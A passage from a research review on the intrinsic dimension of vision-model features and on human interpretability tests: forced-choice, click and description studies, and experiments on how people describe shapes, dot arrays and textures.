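The training objective has a large effect on the effective rank. At b = 16, the effective rank was 2.7 dimensions in the group-lasso version, or 17 percent of the block size, compared with about ten in the other two versions on the same DINOv3 activations. The group-lasso penalty concentrates each block on a few directions. The average stable rank is less sensitive to the objective, staying between two and four in all three versions.

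Block size matters most when blocks are small, because a block of three directions can't have a rank above three. In larger blocks, all the measures rose much more slowly than the block size. But the evidence for large blocks is limited, because Fel and colleagues left out combinations with more than 160,000 directions in total or more than 400 active at once. They tested blocks of 16 directions only in dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 blocks, with 8 or 16 blocks active. The summary describes an average over 32,000 concepts, but dictionaries of about that size in the sweep had blocks of at most four directions, so no block's stable rank could have exceeded four.

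SASA's tests on artificial data show roughly how misleading the rank of a block can be. Groups that matched eight-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.9, but those that matched one-dimensional features still had an effective rank of 7.1, which the penalty on unneeded directions reduced only to 4.2. Spare directions in a group may encode other material, so some of the ten dimensions in DINOv3's blocks may not belong to the concept.

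All these ranks are linear measures, and none shows whether a block contains one concept or several. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension of the block's contributions, together with a test of whether the block mixes concepts, would be closer to the intrinsic dimension of a feature.

### One block for all the curves

Fel and colleagues also trained a featurizer on the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors. A single Grassmannian block of size 16 was active for curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or autoencoder direction had covered a narrow range of orientations. As a drawn curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop.

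Fel and colleagues then separated the loop into harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once per full turn of the curve, the second twice, and so on. The first four held 59, 18, 12 and 7 percent of the variance. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so they checked whether noise had produced the higher ones. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength. The second and third harmonics then held only 0.04 percent each.

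The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every half turn. Cammarata and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier layers, where curve detectors also responded weakly to the opposite orientation.

The block shows that the separate detectors can be treated as parts of one continuous representation. This analysis was purely statistical, so it doesn't show that later layers of InceptionV1 use the representation as a whole. Fel and colleagues did alter blocks in SDXL, an image generator. Moving within a block for pretzels changed how the generated pretzels were twisted and braided.

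The curve block also shows that linear measures can far exceed the intrinsic dimension. Only orientation varied in this test, so the loop has an intrinsic dimension of one. If each harmonic traces a circle in its own plane, and the planes are at right angles to each other, the stable rank is 3.4, the participation ratio is 5.0 and the 95 percent variance count is 8. A DINOv3 block with a stable rank of three might therefore represent a concept with three degrees of freedom, or a single angle.

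## Measuring how well people understand a feature

Intrinsic dimension can serve as a measure of interpretability only if it agrees with a direct measure of how well people understand a feature. Researchers have measured this understanding by asking people to choose which of two images activates a unit, to point to where a feature responds, or to describe the feature in words. These tasks measure somewhat different abilities, and each has flaws that could distort a comparison with intrinsic dimension.

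### Choosing the image that activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice test for units in the middle of a network. A participant sees examples of images that activate a unit of InceptionV1 most strongly and least strongly. The participant then sees two new images, one from each extreme, and must pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the examples were photographs, 82 percent when they were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, and 73 percent when the only example was a single strongly activating photograph. With no examples, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

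Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the test to 767 units from nine models, with about 30 people judging each unit. They call the share of correct answers the interpretability score. With photographs as examples, the models averaged about 80 percent, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), although most were larger and more accurate. Each unit's score is imprecise, because 30 answers at 80 percent correct give a standard error of 7 points. This noise would weaken any correlation between the scores and intrinsic dimension.

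The scores also depend on how strongly the test images activate the unit. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic examples. Units that were easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions. A high score therefore means people can recognise what drives a unit's strongest responses, but they may still be unable to predict its more ordinary ones.

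### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Automated versions replace the participant with a program that compares images. The program in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compares each new image with the unit's strongest examples to find the most similar one, then picks the new image with the closer match. On units from ResNet50, its choices predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed well only in the early layers.

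Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had tuned on human judgments. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongest and weakest examples, q⁺ and q⁻ the new images that do and do not activate the unit, and s(q, E) the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program computes

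D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)],

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αD)),

where p is the estimated probability of a correct choice. Averaging p over 20 pairs of new images gives the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Suppose the activating image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. D is then 0.35. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying D by that value would make p only 0.51, and no pair of images could reach 0.66. Since the published scores go up to 0.99, the calculation probably divided by 0.16 instead, which makes p 0.90 in this example.

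Across units, the score correlated with the human results at 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. To test the score's predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models, then gave 236 people the forced-choice test on these units. The human scores correlated with the predictions at 0.85, which is strong evidence that the program can replace people in this test. The program allowed them to score more than 70 million units from 835 models. The model averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

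### Correct answers without understanding

In a forced-choice test, people can succeed by elimination. If the weakest examples show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, a participant can reject it without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much elimination helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so without elimination, accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent.

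Instead, participants were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 answers from 46 people). Both results are significantly above chance, and their 95 percent confidence intervals, 58.1 to 62.0 and 51.3 to 55.9, do not overlap. The test is therefore easier to pass without understanding the feature for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

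In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline and conclude that the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. As a share of the possible improvement, the results are 57.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 percent for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The safer conclusion is that forced-choice scores cannot rank models that are only a few points apart.

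The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness. If the strong examples are equally similar to both new images, their terms cancel and D becomes s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). D is still positive whenever the non-activating image looks more like the weak examples than the activating image does. The size of the effect probably varies between units as well as models, so correcting each model's average would not be enough to compare the score with the dimension of individual features.

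### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues published results from two tests that had no wrong image to eliminate. They tested sparse autoencoder directions instead of neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had found in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), a study of convolutional networks, that testing neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

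The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

To choose comparable features, the researchers took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different features. They excluded features that were active on more than 10 percent of image patches. The results therefore apply to features that matter for classification and may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

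For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responded. About 440 people took part, giving more than 15,000 responses. Colin and colleagues kept the 377 people who passed their quality checks and about 13,400 of the responses.

In the click test, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value at the click, and m the share whose values are no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

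s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

A click on a spot of average strength scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m. In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues stated that this average would be 0.5, which is true only when m is 0.5. If a feature responds in a small region, m might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35. The scale therefore puts features with small active regions at a slight disadvantage. The study also has no control in which people click without informative examples, so some of the score may come from people clicking on the main object.

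In the second test, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues collected about three descriptions for each of about 300 features per model, and scored them in two ways:

- Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. CLIP, which can represent text and images in the same space, compares the description with a crop around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs. The score is the average cosine similarity.
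- Agreement measures whether people give similar descriptions. A language model called MPNet represents each description as a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between descriptions of the same feature by different people.

Together these correspond to accuracy and consistency, the two parts of describability. The table gives each model's median scores and the average confidence. The last column shows how often the model agrees with people about which of three objects is the odd one out, from Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026).

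| Model | Click score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | Odd-one-out match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8 |

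ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on the click test, plausibility and agreement, but the size of its lead depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

People's confidence was only weakly related to the quality of their descriptions, with a correlation of 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore no substitute for testing them. These correlations do not match the model averages in the table, so they were probably calculated across individual features or descriptions.

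Across models, the click score correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82, and Colin and colleagues suggest that one of the tests may be enough in future. That may work for ranking models, but people can do well on one test and poorly on the other for an individual feature, so a study that compares dimension with describability feature by feature would still need the descriptions.

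### What predicts the scores

Colin and colleagues found two properties of models that went with higher scores. One is locality, the degree to which a feature responds in a small part of the image. They measured it with the Hoyer index,

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1),

where x₁ to xₙ are the heatmap values at the n pixels. H is 0 when the heatmap is uniform and 1 when all of the response is at a single pixel. Locality had correlations of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

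A small active region may be easier to understand because it shows people what to look at. But the Hoyer index ignores where the active pixels are, so scattered pixels can score as high as a compact spot. A second measure, the compressibility of the heatmaps, is more sensitive to grouping, and it correlated significantly only with agreement.

Within models, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship in their 2023 forced-choice study between a unit's score and how concentrated its activations were within the image, or how rarely it was active. The studies used different units and tasks, so both results could be right. Models with more local features might be easier to understand overall even if locality does not identify the clearest features within a model.

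The other predictor is coarse-grained alignment, or agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. Its reported correlation was 0.84 with the click score and 0.85 with both plausibility and agreement. Alignment on fine differences, such as those between two butterfly species, did not predict any of the scores.

With only six models, all of these correlations are fragile. Colin and colleagues label them as rank correlations, but some of the reported values, such as 0.84 and 0.91, are impossible for six models without ties, where the highest possible rank correlations are 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83. They are probably ordinary correlations. The rank correlation between coarse-grained alignment and the click score, calculated from the table, is 0.77, which is not significant for six models.

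The sample of six models is also too small to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is largely independent of how well a model performs its tasks. They found no significant correlation with performance, but with so few models an ordinary correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. Their estimates for image classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, in line with the negative relationship across 835 models in the automated study.

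Changing a model's alignment directly gave a different result for fine-grained similarity. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version tuned on human judgments of fine visual similarity. The tuned model had a higher click score (86.8 versus 71.2) but lower ImageNet accuracy (77 percent versus 84). The six models in the main study may have been too alike in fine-grained alignment to show the effect, since their scores ranged only from 83.5 to 87.8 percent, while the tuned model reached 95.5. The tuned model's features also looked more local and less visually rich, so locality may explain the improvement.

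### What the text-image model rewards and misses

Plausibility scores range only from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature average 0.19, and the best and worst models in the table differ by just 0.021. Adding detail to a description made a larger difference in one example, where CLIP gave "stingray" 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" 0.290 when comparing them with image crops. With whole images, both scored 0.312. People therefore score higher on crops when they identify the relevant part, but they can score well on whole images by naming the main object.

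The crops could favour local features, because each covers about 18 percent of the image and may cut off a feature that extends further. However, the supervised models still came first when Colin and colleagues used whole images. They also tried six other text-image models as scorers. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with the original ones at 0.70 to 0.91. ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models with every scorer, but the order of those four depended on the scorer. CLIP ranked first among them with the original scorer and third with one called BLIP. Plausibility is therefore better for detecting broad differences than for ranking similar models.

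A more basic problem is that plausibility uses only images that activate the feature. For the InceptionV1 curve detector that often responds to clocks, "clock" might score well. A vague description such as "an animal" could also fit all nine crops and score well, even though it fits thousands of images that do not activate the feature. Agreement doesn't solve this, because several people can make the same mistake.

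CLIP may also give low scores to correct descriptions of patterns that captions rarely mention, such as an edge at a particular angle. Simple geometric features like this are the most likely to have a low intrinsic dimension, so the low scores would make low-dimensional features seem harder to describe than they are.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) changes a feature's strength inside the vision model and uses a language model to explain the effect. This tests what the feature does, without relying on the examples that activate it most strongly, which can lead to explanations that describe things that merely occur alongside the feature. The explanation still depends on what the language model can recognise and put into words.

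### Whether sparse autoencoder features are interpretable

Other work from 2026 questions whether vision features from sparse autoencoders are as clear as researchers often assume. The features can also change when researchers repeat the training. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model and found close matches for 84 percent of DINOv2's features, but for only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the models' click scores by at most 3.3 points, so instability does not explain the differences between models. Still, anyone who measures the dimension of a single feature should check that it also appears in a second autoencoder.

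*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts an automated test designed for language models. One model writes captions for the 16 squares of each image. A language model reads the captions and the feature's response for each square of five strongly activating images, then infers what the feature detects. It uses this explanation to predict the responses in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

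The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Low scores may not mean the features are unclear, because captions leave out visual detail and the language model may misread them. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero in one combination, so the captions carry some useful information. The lowest scores came from autoencoders that kept about 20 percent of their directions active at once. Most of Colin and colleagues' autoencoders kept only 0.5 percent active, so these scores are not good evidence about Colin and colleagues' features.

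The evidence that this score matches human understanding is thin. Chiaburu and colleagues compared it with the predictions of 16 people for two features, "branches" and "water". The correlation was 0.62 across 14 images, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. They also found no strong correlation between the score and a measure of how similar a feature's activating images are, or between the score and standard technical measures such as reconstruction accuracy. Comparing dimension with interpretability could therefore give different results depending on which interpretability score researchers choose.

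*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids both captions and new participants by using images that people have already labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, the method finds a small group of features that are active on images with that label and on few others. It allows more than one feature because an autoencoder may split an attribute into several. The researchers then test the match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute. If the belly changes from plain to striped, at least one of the features matched to stripes should become active, and those matched to a plain belly should switch off.

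As a check, Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, whose features should be meaningless. Only their own two measures reliably distinguished the trained autoencoders from the untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less accurately when an attribute changed, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. The method covers only labelled attributes, so a clear feature for an unlabelled pattern would count as a failure. *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) still described establishing the precise visual meaning of sparse features as a challenge.

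## Whether low dimension makes a feature easier to describe in words

Using low intrinsic dimension as a sign of interpretability assumes that features with few degrees of freedom are easier to describe in words. There is a good argument for this when people describe one member of a set, such as a particular curve. But people who say what a feature responds to are naming the whole set, such as "curves", and the argument fails for that task. No published study appears to compare the dimension of individual visual features with people's descriptions of them, so the evidence comes from related experiments on shapes, textures and captions.

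### The argument from message length

Suppose a speaker wants to point out one member of a set to a listener who already knows the set, and rounds each coordinate to one of ten values. This divides a two-dimensional set into 10² = 100 cells, and picking one takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A ten-dimensional set has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, cells, and picking one takes about 33 bits. If the language has ten words for each coordinate, the speaker needs two words for the two-dimensional set and ten for the ten-dimensional set.

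With k steps along each of d dimensions, the message needs

L = d log₂ k

bits. Halving the size of the steps adds one bit per dimension, so it costs two extra bits in the two-dimensional set and ten in the ten-dimensional one. Intrinsic dimension therefore measures how fast a description grows as it becomes more precise.

At any fixed precision, the length of a description also depends on how far the feature extends and how common its values are. A one-dimensional curve long enough to have 1,000 noticeable steps takes 10 bits, more than the surface with 100 cells. The formula also assumes that all cells are equally common. Suppose each property in the ten-dimensional set takes its usual value 90 percent of the time, and the other nine values share the remaining 10 percent. The average message then shrinks from 33 bits to 7.9, because the speaker mostly needs to mention only the exceptions.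 Ordinary descriptions also leave out what is usual, such as the fact that a dog has four legs.

The listener must also be able to notice a feature's degrees of freedom. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, modelled how people choose which of two images is closer to a reference image. The model generally stopped improving within ten dimensions for distortions such as blur and compression, but needed roughly ten times as many for similarity of content. Participants judged images and did not describe them, but the results suggest that people attend to far fewer dimensions than pixel space has, and that the number depends on the task. The dimension of a set of patches in pixel space may therefore differ a lot from the number of properties a speaker would think to mention.

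### Describing a member and naming the set

The word "tree" covers images that differ in height, branching, foliage, season, lighting and much else, so the set has a great many degrees of freedom. The word is no longer for that. Choosing one noun from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 15.6 bits, whether it refers to a set of two dimensions or two thousand. By contrast, consider the closed outlines whose distance from the centre at angle θ is

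r = 1 + a sin 3θ + b cos 5θ.

Only a and b vary, so the set has two dimensions, but English has no word for the set. Someone could coin a short one, but it would mean nothing to a listener who had not already learned the set.

A speaker without a name can give a rule instead. Rules state what stays fixed, while dimension counts what varies, so a set with many degrees of freedom can have a very short rule. "Any patch whose values average zero" leaves 107 of the 108 dimensions of a 6 by 6 colour patch free. More generally, specifying a flat d-dimensional set through the origin of a D-dimensional space takes

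d(D − d)

numbers. Each of the d directions has D coordinates, but d² of these numbers can change without changing the set, because many choices of directions span the same one. For a 108-dimensional patch space, the result is 212 numbers when d is 2, 2,916 when d is 54, and 212 again when d is 106. A flat set is therefore cheap to specify if it has very few dimensions or nearly all of them. The sets that features respond to are usually curved, and people do not describe them with equations, so this is only an analogy. It does show that having few degrees of freedom is not the only way to have a short rule.

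How easily people can describe a feature also depends on the concepts they already have. For example, eight cards could cover every combination of red or blue, round or square, and large or small. The rule "red" selects four of them. The rule "an odd number of the properties red, round and large" also selects four, but it is much harder to learn. *The language of geometry* recounts Feldman's finding that the length of the shortest rule captures how hard people find concepts of this kind. The rule has to be written in basic terms that people already know, and intrinsic dimension contains no information about those terms.

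The claim that low-dimensional features are easy to describe is about whole sets of images. When Colin and colleagues show people nine images and ask what the feature represents, "a dog's ear" is a complete answer, even though it doesn't specify which ear. Variation among the images might even make the feature easier to describe. If they share an ear but differ in breed, lighting and background, the ear stands out. Images from a nearly one-dimensional set may also share a size, a colour and a position, so the viewer can't tell which of these the feature depends on.

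Someone who wants to know what a feature conveyed about a particular image needs a description of a member. Goodfire reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional, typically with two to four dimensions by its linear measure. For a curve feature of this kind, a full description gives the orientation and anything else that varies, as well as the word "curve". The argument from message length applies here, so a lower dimension should allow a shorter description.

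### Spoken descriptions of simple and complex images

If the argument is right, descriptions of single images should keep getting longer as the images gain degrees of freedom. Sun and Firestone (2021) ran three relevant experiments in *Seeing and Speaking*. They asked people online to describe artificial images aloud, then used speech recognition to count the words.

In one experiment, 251 people described random shapes with 3 to 34 sides. Sun and Firestone measured each shape's complexity from its skeleton, a branching line that runs down the middle of its parts, and gave higher scores to skeletons with more branches and bends. In another, 314 people described 6 by 6 arrays of dots in six shades of blue. The arrays ranged from an orderly gradient to a thorough mixture. In the last, 303 people watched a disc move along a path with between 1 and 20 changes of direction and described its movement.

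| What people described | Recordings | Average words | Variation in length explained by a straight line | Variation explained by a curve | Correlation of complexity with words for randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 3,818 | 41 | 29% | 41% | 0.42 |
| Dot arrays | 3,991 | 35 | 51% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Moving disc | 3,245 | 22 | 7% | 17% | 0.59 |

In all three experiments, the best-fitting curve was an inverted U. Descriptions were short for the simplest images, longest for moderately complex ones and short again for the most complex.

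Sun and Firestone came close to varying intrinsic dimension directly with the moving disc, though they did not measure it. Apart from its starting point, a path of fixed length with t turns has 2t + 1 degrees of freedom, because each of its t + 1 segments has a direction and all but one of the lengths can vary freely. The paths therefore ranged from 3 to 41 degrees of freedom. If each degree of freedom were recorded as one of ten values, a full description would grow from 10 bits to 136, but the spoken descriptions got shorter over most of that range.

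The choice of words helps to explain why. People were more likely to call complex images "random", "irregular" or "crazy", which leaves out the particular arrangement. Describing a fully mixed dot array exactly could take as many as 81 bits, because 36 dots with six of each shade have about 3 × 10²⁴ possible arrangements. "A random pattern of blue dots" takes six words and fits nearly all of them. Such a description names a large set of images instead of specifying one, which Sun and Firestone call lossy compression.

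The evidence that descriptions shorten at high complexity is stronger than the evidence that they lengthen before that. Sun and Firestone fitted separate straight lines on either side of a turning point. For the disc, the rise was not statistically significant. For the dot arrays, both lines were significant, but the number of arrays in each part of the test implies that descriptions lengthened only up to about 10 percent disorder. Limited memory may have shortened the descriptions of the disc, since people could not replay its path, but Sun and Firestone argue that this would have produced a plateau rather than a decline.

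Word counts also don't show whether a listener would have identified the right image. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separates the length of an image description from its specificity, defined as how well it picks out the target from a set of other images. A short description can be more specific than a long one. The short descriptions of mixed dot arrays were easy to produce, but most would have been useless for finding the right array among other mixed ones.

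### Concepts at both extremes of visual complexity

Shi, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization* (ICML 2023). They trained image classifiers on six collections and ordered the collections by visual complexity, using the entropy of the images in each category. They then ranked a network's units by how distinctive each was of a category and counted how many were needed to tell that category from the others. They used this count as the category's description length.

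The logarithm of the average number of units was 0.10 for LEGO bricks, 2.91 for flat geometric shapes, 3.08 for rendered objects, 5.08 for animals, 2.74 for scenes and 1.28 for ImageNet photographs. If these are natural logarithms, the average was about one unit for LEGO bricks, 161 for animals and four for ImageNet photographs. Shi and colleagues suggest that people and networks describe a ball by its shape and a canteen by its serving windows, tables and chairs, but recognise a dog by its overall look. A dog's appearance is complicated, but a single unit that responds to the whole animal can represent it.

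This supports the idea that a visually complex concept can have a compact label. But description length here is measured in network units, not words. With only six collections, other differences between them could also produce the curve. For example, description length also depends on which other categories a concept has to be told apart from. The animal collection contains only animals, so its categories may need more units because they resemble one another. In ImageNet, a dog also has to be told apart from buses and teapots, which may be easier.

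Other studies of people have mixed results. Sun and Firestone cite a study by Lewis and Frank in which people chose longer names for objects with more parts, a pattern that appeared across 80 languages. This is some evidence that complexity affects names as well as descriptions, though a longer name is not necessarily harder to produce. *Norms for a Pictographic System* measured how far people agreed on names for the pictures in a communication aid. Agreement correlated at −0.17 with visual complexity (about 3 percent of the variation) and at 0.43 with familiarity of the concept (about 19 percent). If features behave like these pictures, agreement on a feature's name will depend more on how familiar the concept is than on how complex it looks.

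Even visual complexity depends on more than the number of parts. *Topological structure and the creation of visual complexity* gives the example of Tetris pieces, which all contain four blocks. The straight piece and the square look simpler than the T-shaped one.

### Forty-seven words for textures

Textures are a stronger test of whether high-dimensional patterns can have names, because texture patches can have dozens of degrees of freedom even when a few statistics define the texture. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues built a vocabulary of 47 texture words, including "cracked", "fibrous", "marbled" and "woven". They started with 98 words from earlier psychological research, dropped those about surface shape, such as "corrugated", or without a clear visual meaning, such as "messy", and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiralled". They then collected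 120 images for each word, using votes from three online workers and their own final check.

A set of images can have a high dimension and still have a familiar one-word name. Choosing one of the 47 words takes at most 5.6 bits, less than specifying one member of a two-dimensional set with ten steps per axis, but the images under each word vary widely. "Cracked" applies to both dry mud and old paint, and the cracks follow a different path in every image.

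The collection cannot show how often textures have names, because Cimpoi and colleagues started with words and searched for matching images, which excluded textures without names. A vision model learns its features before people look for words to describe them, so nameless features could be common.

Cimpoi and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the patterns each word describes. Regularity was a poor guide to its scores out of 100. The regular pattern "chequered" scored 95.7 and the irregular "blotchy" 29.6, which fits the idea that regular patterns have clearer names, but the irregular "cracked" and "cobwebbed" scored 83.9 and 87.6, compared with 50.3 and 31.0 for the regular "grid" and "grooved". The scores also depend on the image measurements available to the classifier and how much the words overlap, so they are at best indirect evidence about people.

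Describing a single texture image takes more words than naming its category, which takes only one. In *Describing Visual Textures Using Natural Language*, Timm showed each image and its texture word to five online workers and asked for a detailed description. After unsuitable answers were removed, 5,369 images remained, with an average of 4.6 descriptions and 18.5 phrases per image, or about four phrases per description. Workers were told to give at least five words or phrases, which exaggerates the difference.

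The phrases worked somewhat like coordinates, in that they described separate properties such as colour, spacing and material, and people could not tell their original order from a shuffled one. The collection contained 22,854 different phrases, but only 940 appeared with at least ten images. Four phrases drawn from those 940 carry at most 35 bits, about as much as ten coordinates with ten possible values each. Specifying a texture patch with 31 free dimensions at the same precision would take 103 bits, so even a fairly detailed description leaves most of such a patch unspecified.

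### Text alignment and the dimension of a representation

In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' *Describe-to-Score* (2025), training a network to match images with text increased the dimension of its representation. If low dimension made visual information easier to express in words, this training might be expected to reduce the dimension. The network learned to predict how visually complex an image is, using training images captioned by another model. Training pushed its representation of each image towards a text model's representation of the caption and away from those of other captions. After training, the network needed only the image.

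Alignment raised the participation ratio from 1.7 to 14.2 for the visual representation and from 4.9 to 28.4 for the combined visual and text representation. The text representation stayed at 50.2 because its encoder did not change during training.

The starting value is probably low because, before alignment, the network only had to produce one number for each image, and a representation with little more than one strong direction is enough for that. Matching images with captions also requires the network to distinguish scenes that have the same complexity but different contents. This is closer to describing the members of a set than to naming the set, so by the argument from message length, the dimension should be higher.

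The participation ratio measures the dimension of the whole representation, so the result does not show that high-dimensional features are easier to describe. Fourteen independent one-dimensional features could give the same ratio as a single feature that varies in 14 directions. Alignment could therefore have added simple features, made existing features more complex, or both. The participation ratio is also a linear measure, so the number of degrees of freedom may be smaller than the ratio.

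It is also unclear how much the wording of the captions mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with random sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual complexity fell only from 0.954 to 0.941. Repeating the dimension measurement with random sentences would show whether meaningful text caused the increase or whether pushing images apart during training was enough. Nobody was asked to describe the features, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about how easy they are to put into words.

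### No direct test of single features

It is unclear which paper first claimed that low-dimensional visual features are easier to describe. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) comes closest among early papers. It argues that people can interpret a high-dimensional space intuitively only after it is reduced, usually to three dimensions or fewer. That argument concerns how to show a model's internal space to a viewer, and it does not imply that a feature whose images vary in three ways will have a name.

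Several studies cover part of the comparison between a feature's dimension and how easily it can be described. The 2024 study by Fel and colleagues scored the complexity of individual features by how much processing a network needed to extract them, rather than by their dimension. Colin and colleagues collected human descriptions of features and related the quality of the descriptions to how local the features were and how closely the model's similarity judgments matched people's. Dalili and Mahdavi found that groups of several directions in a language model were slightly harder to explain than single directions, but they compared two methods and did not relate each group's dimension to its score.

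The descriptions collected by Colin and colleagues could support a first test. For each of six models, they divided the features into ten bands by how well people predicted where the features respond, and took about 30 from each band. This gave about 300 features per model, ranging from hard to easy to predict. A researcher could estimate the dimension of each feature's activating patches and correlate it with how plausible the descriptions are and how well they agree. With 300 features, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16. Noise in the dimension estimates and the scores would weaken the measured correlation, so the test could still miss a small one.

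Such a study would need to control for other properties of the features. Dogs have many more degrees of freedom than edges, for example, but appear in captions much more often. If familiar objects dominate the sample, dimension might seem to make features easier to describe when familiarity is the real cause. Comparing features with similarly common names, similarly sized active regions and similar activation rates would be more convincing.

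The study should also test descriptions of members separately from names for sets. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity Constrained Descriptive Auto Encoding* (2024) measures how long a caption must be to distinguish two images, which could be adapted to patches from one feature. Random pairs would be too easy, because two members of a high-dimensional set usually differ in many ways and mentioning one difference may be enough. The listener should instead choose the target from a group that includes its close neighbours. If each neighbour differs by one step in one property, a member of a two-dimensional set has up to four neighbours and a member of a ten-dimensional set has up to 20. The speaker has to mention every property to exclude them all, so the task would measure the increase in description length that the argument from message length predicts.

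### Automatic verbal explanations

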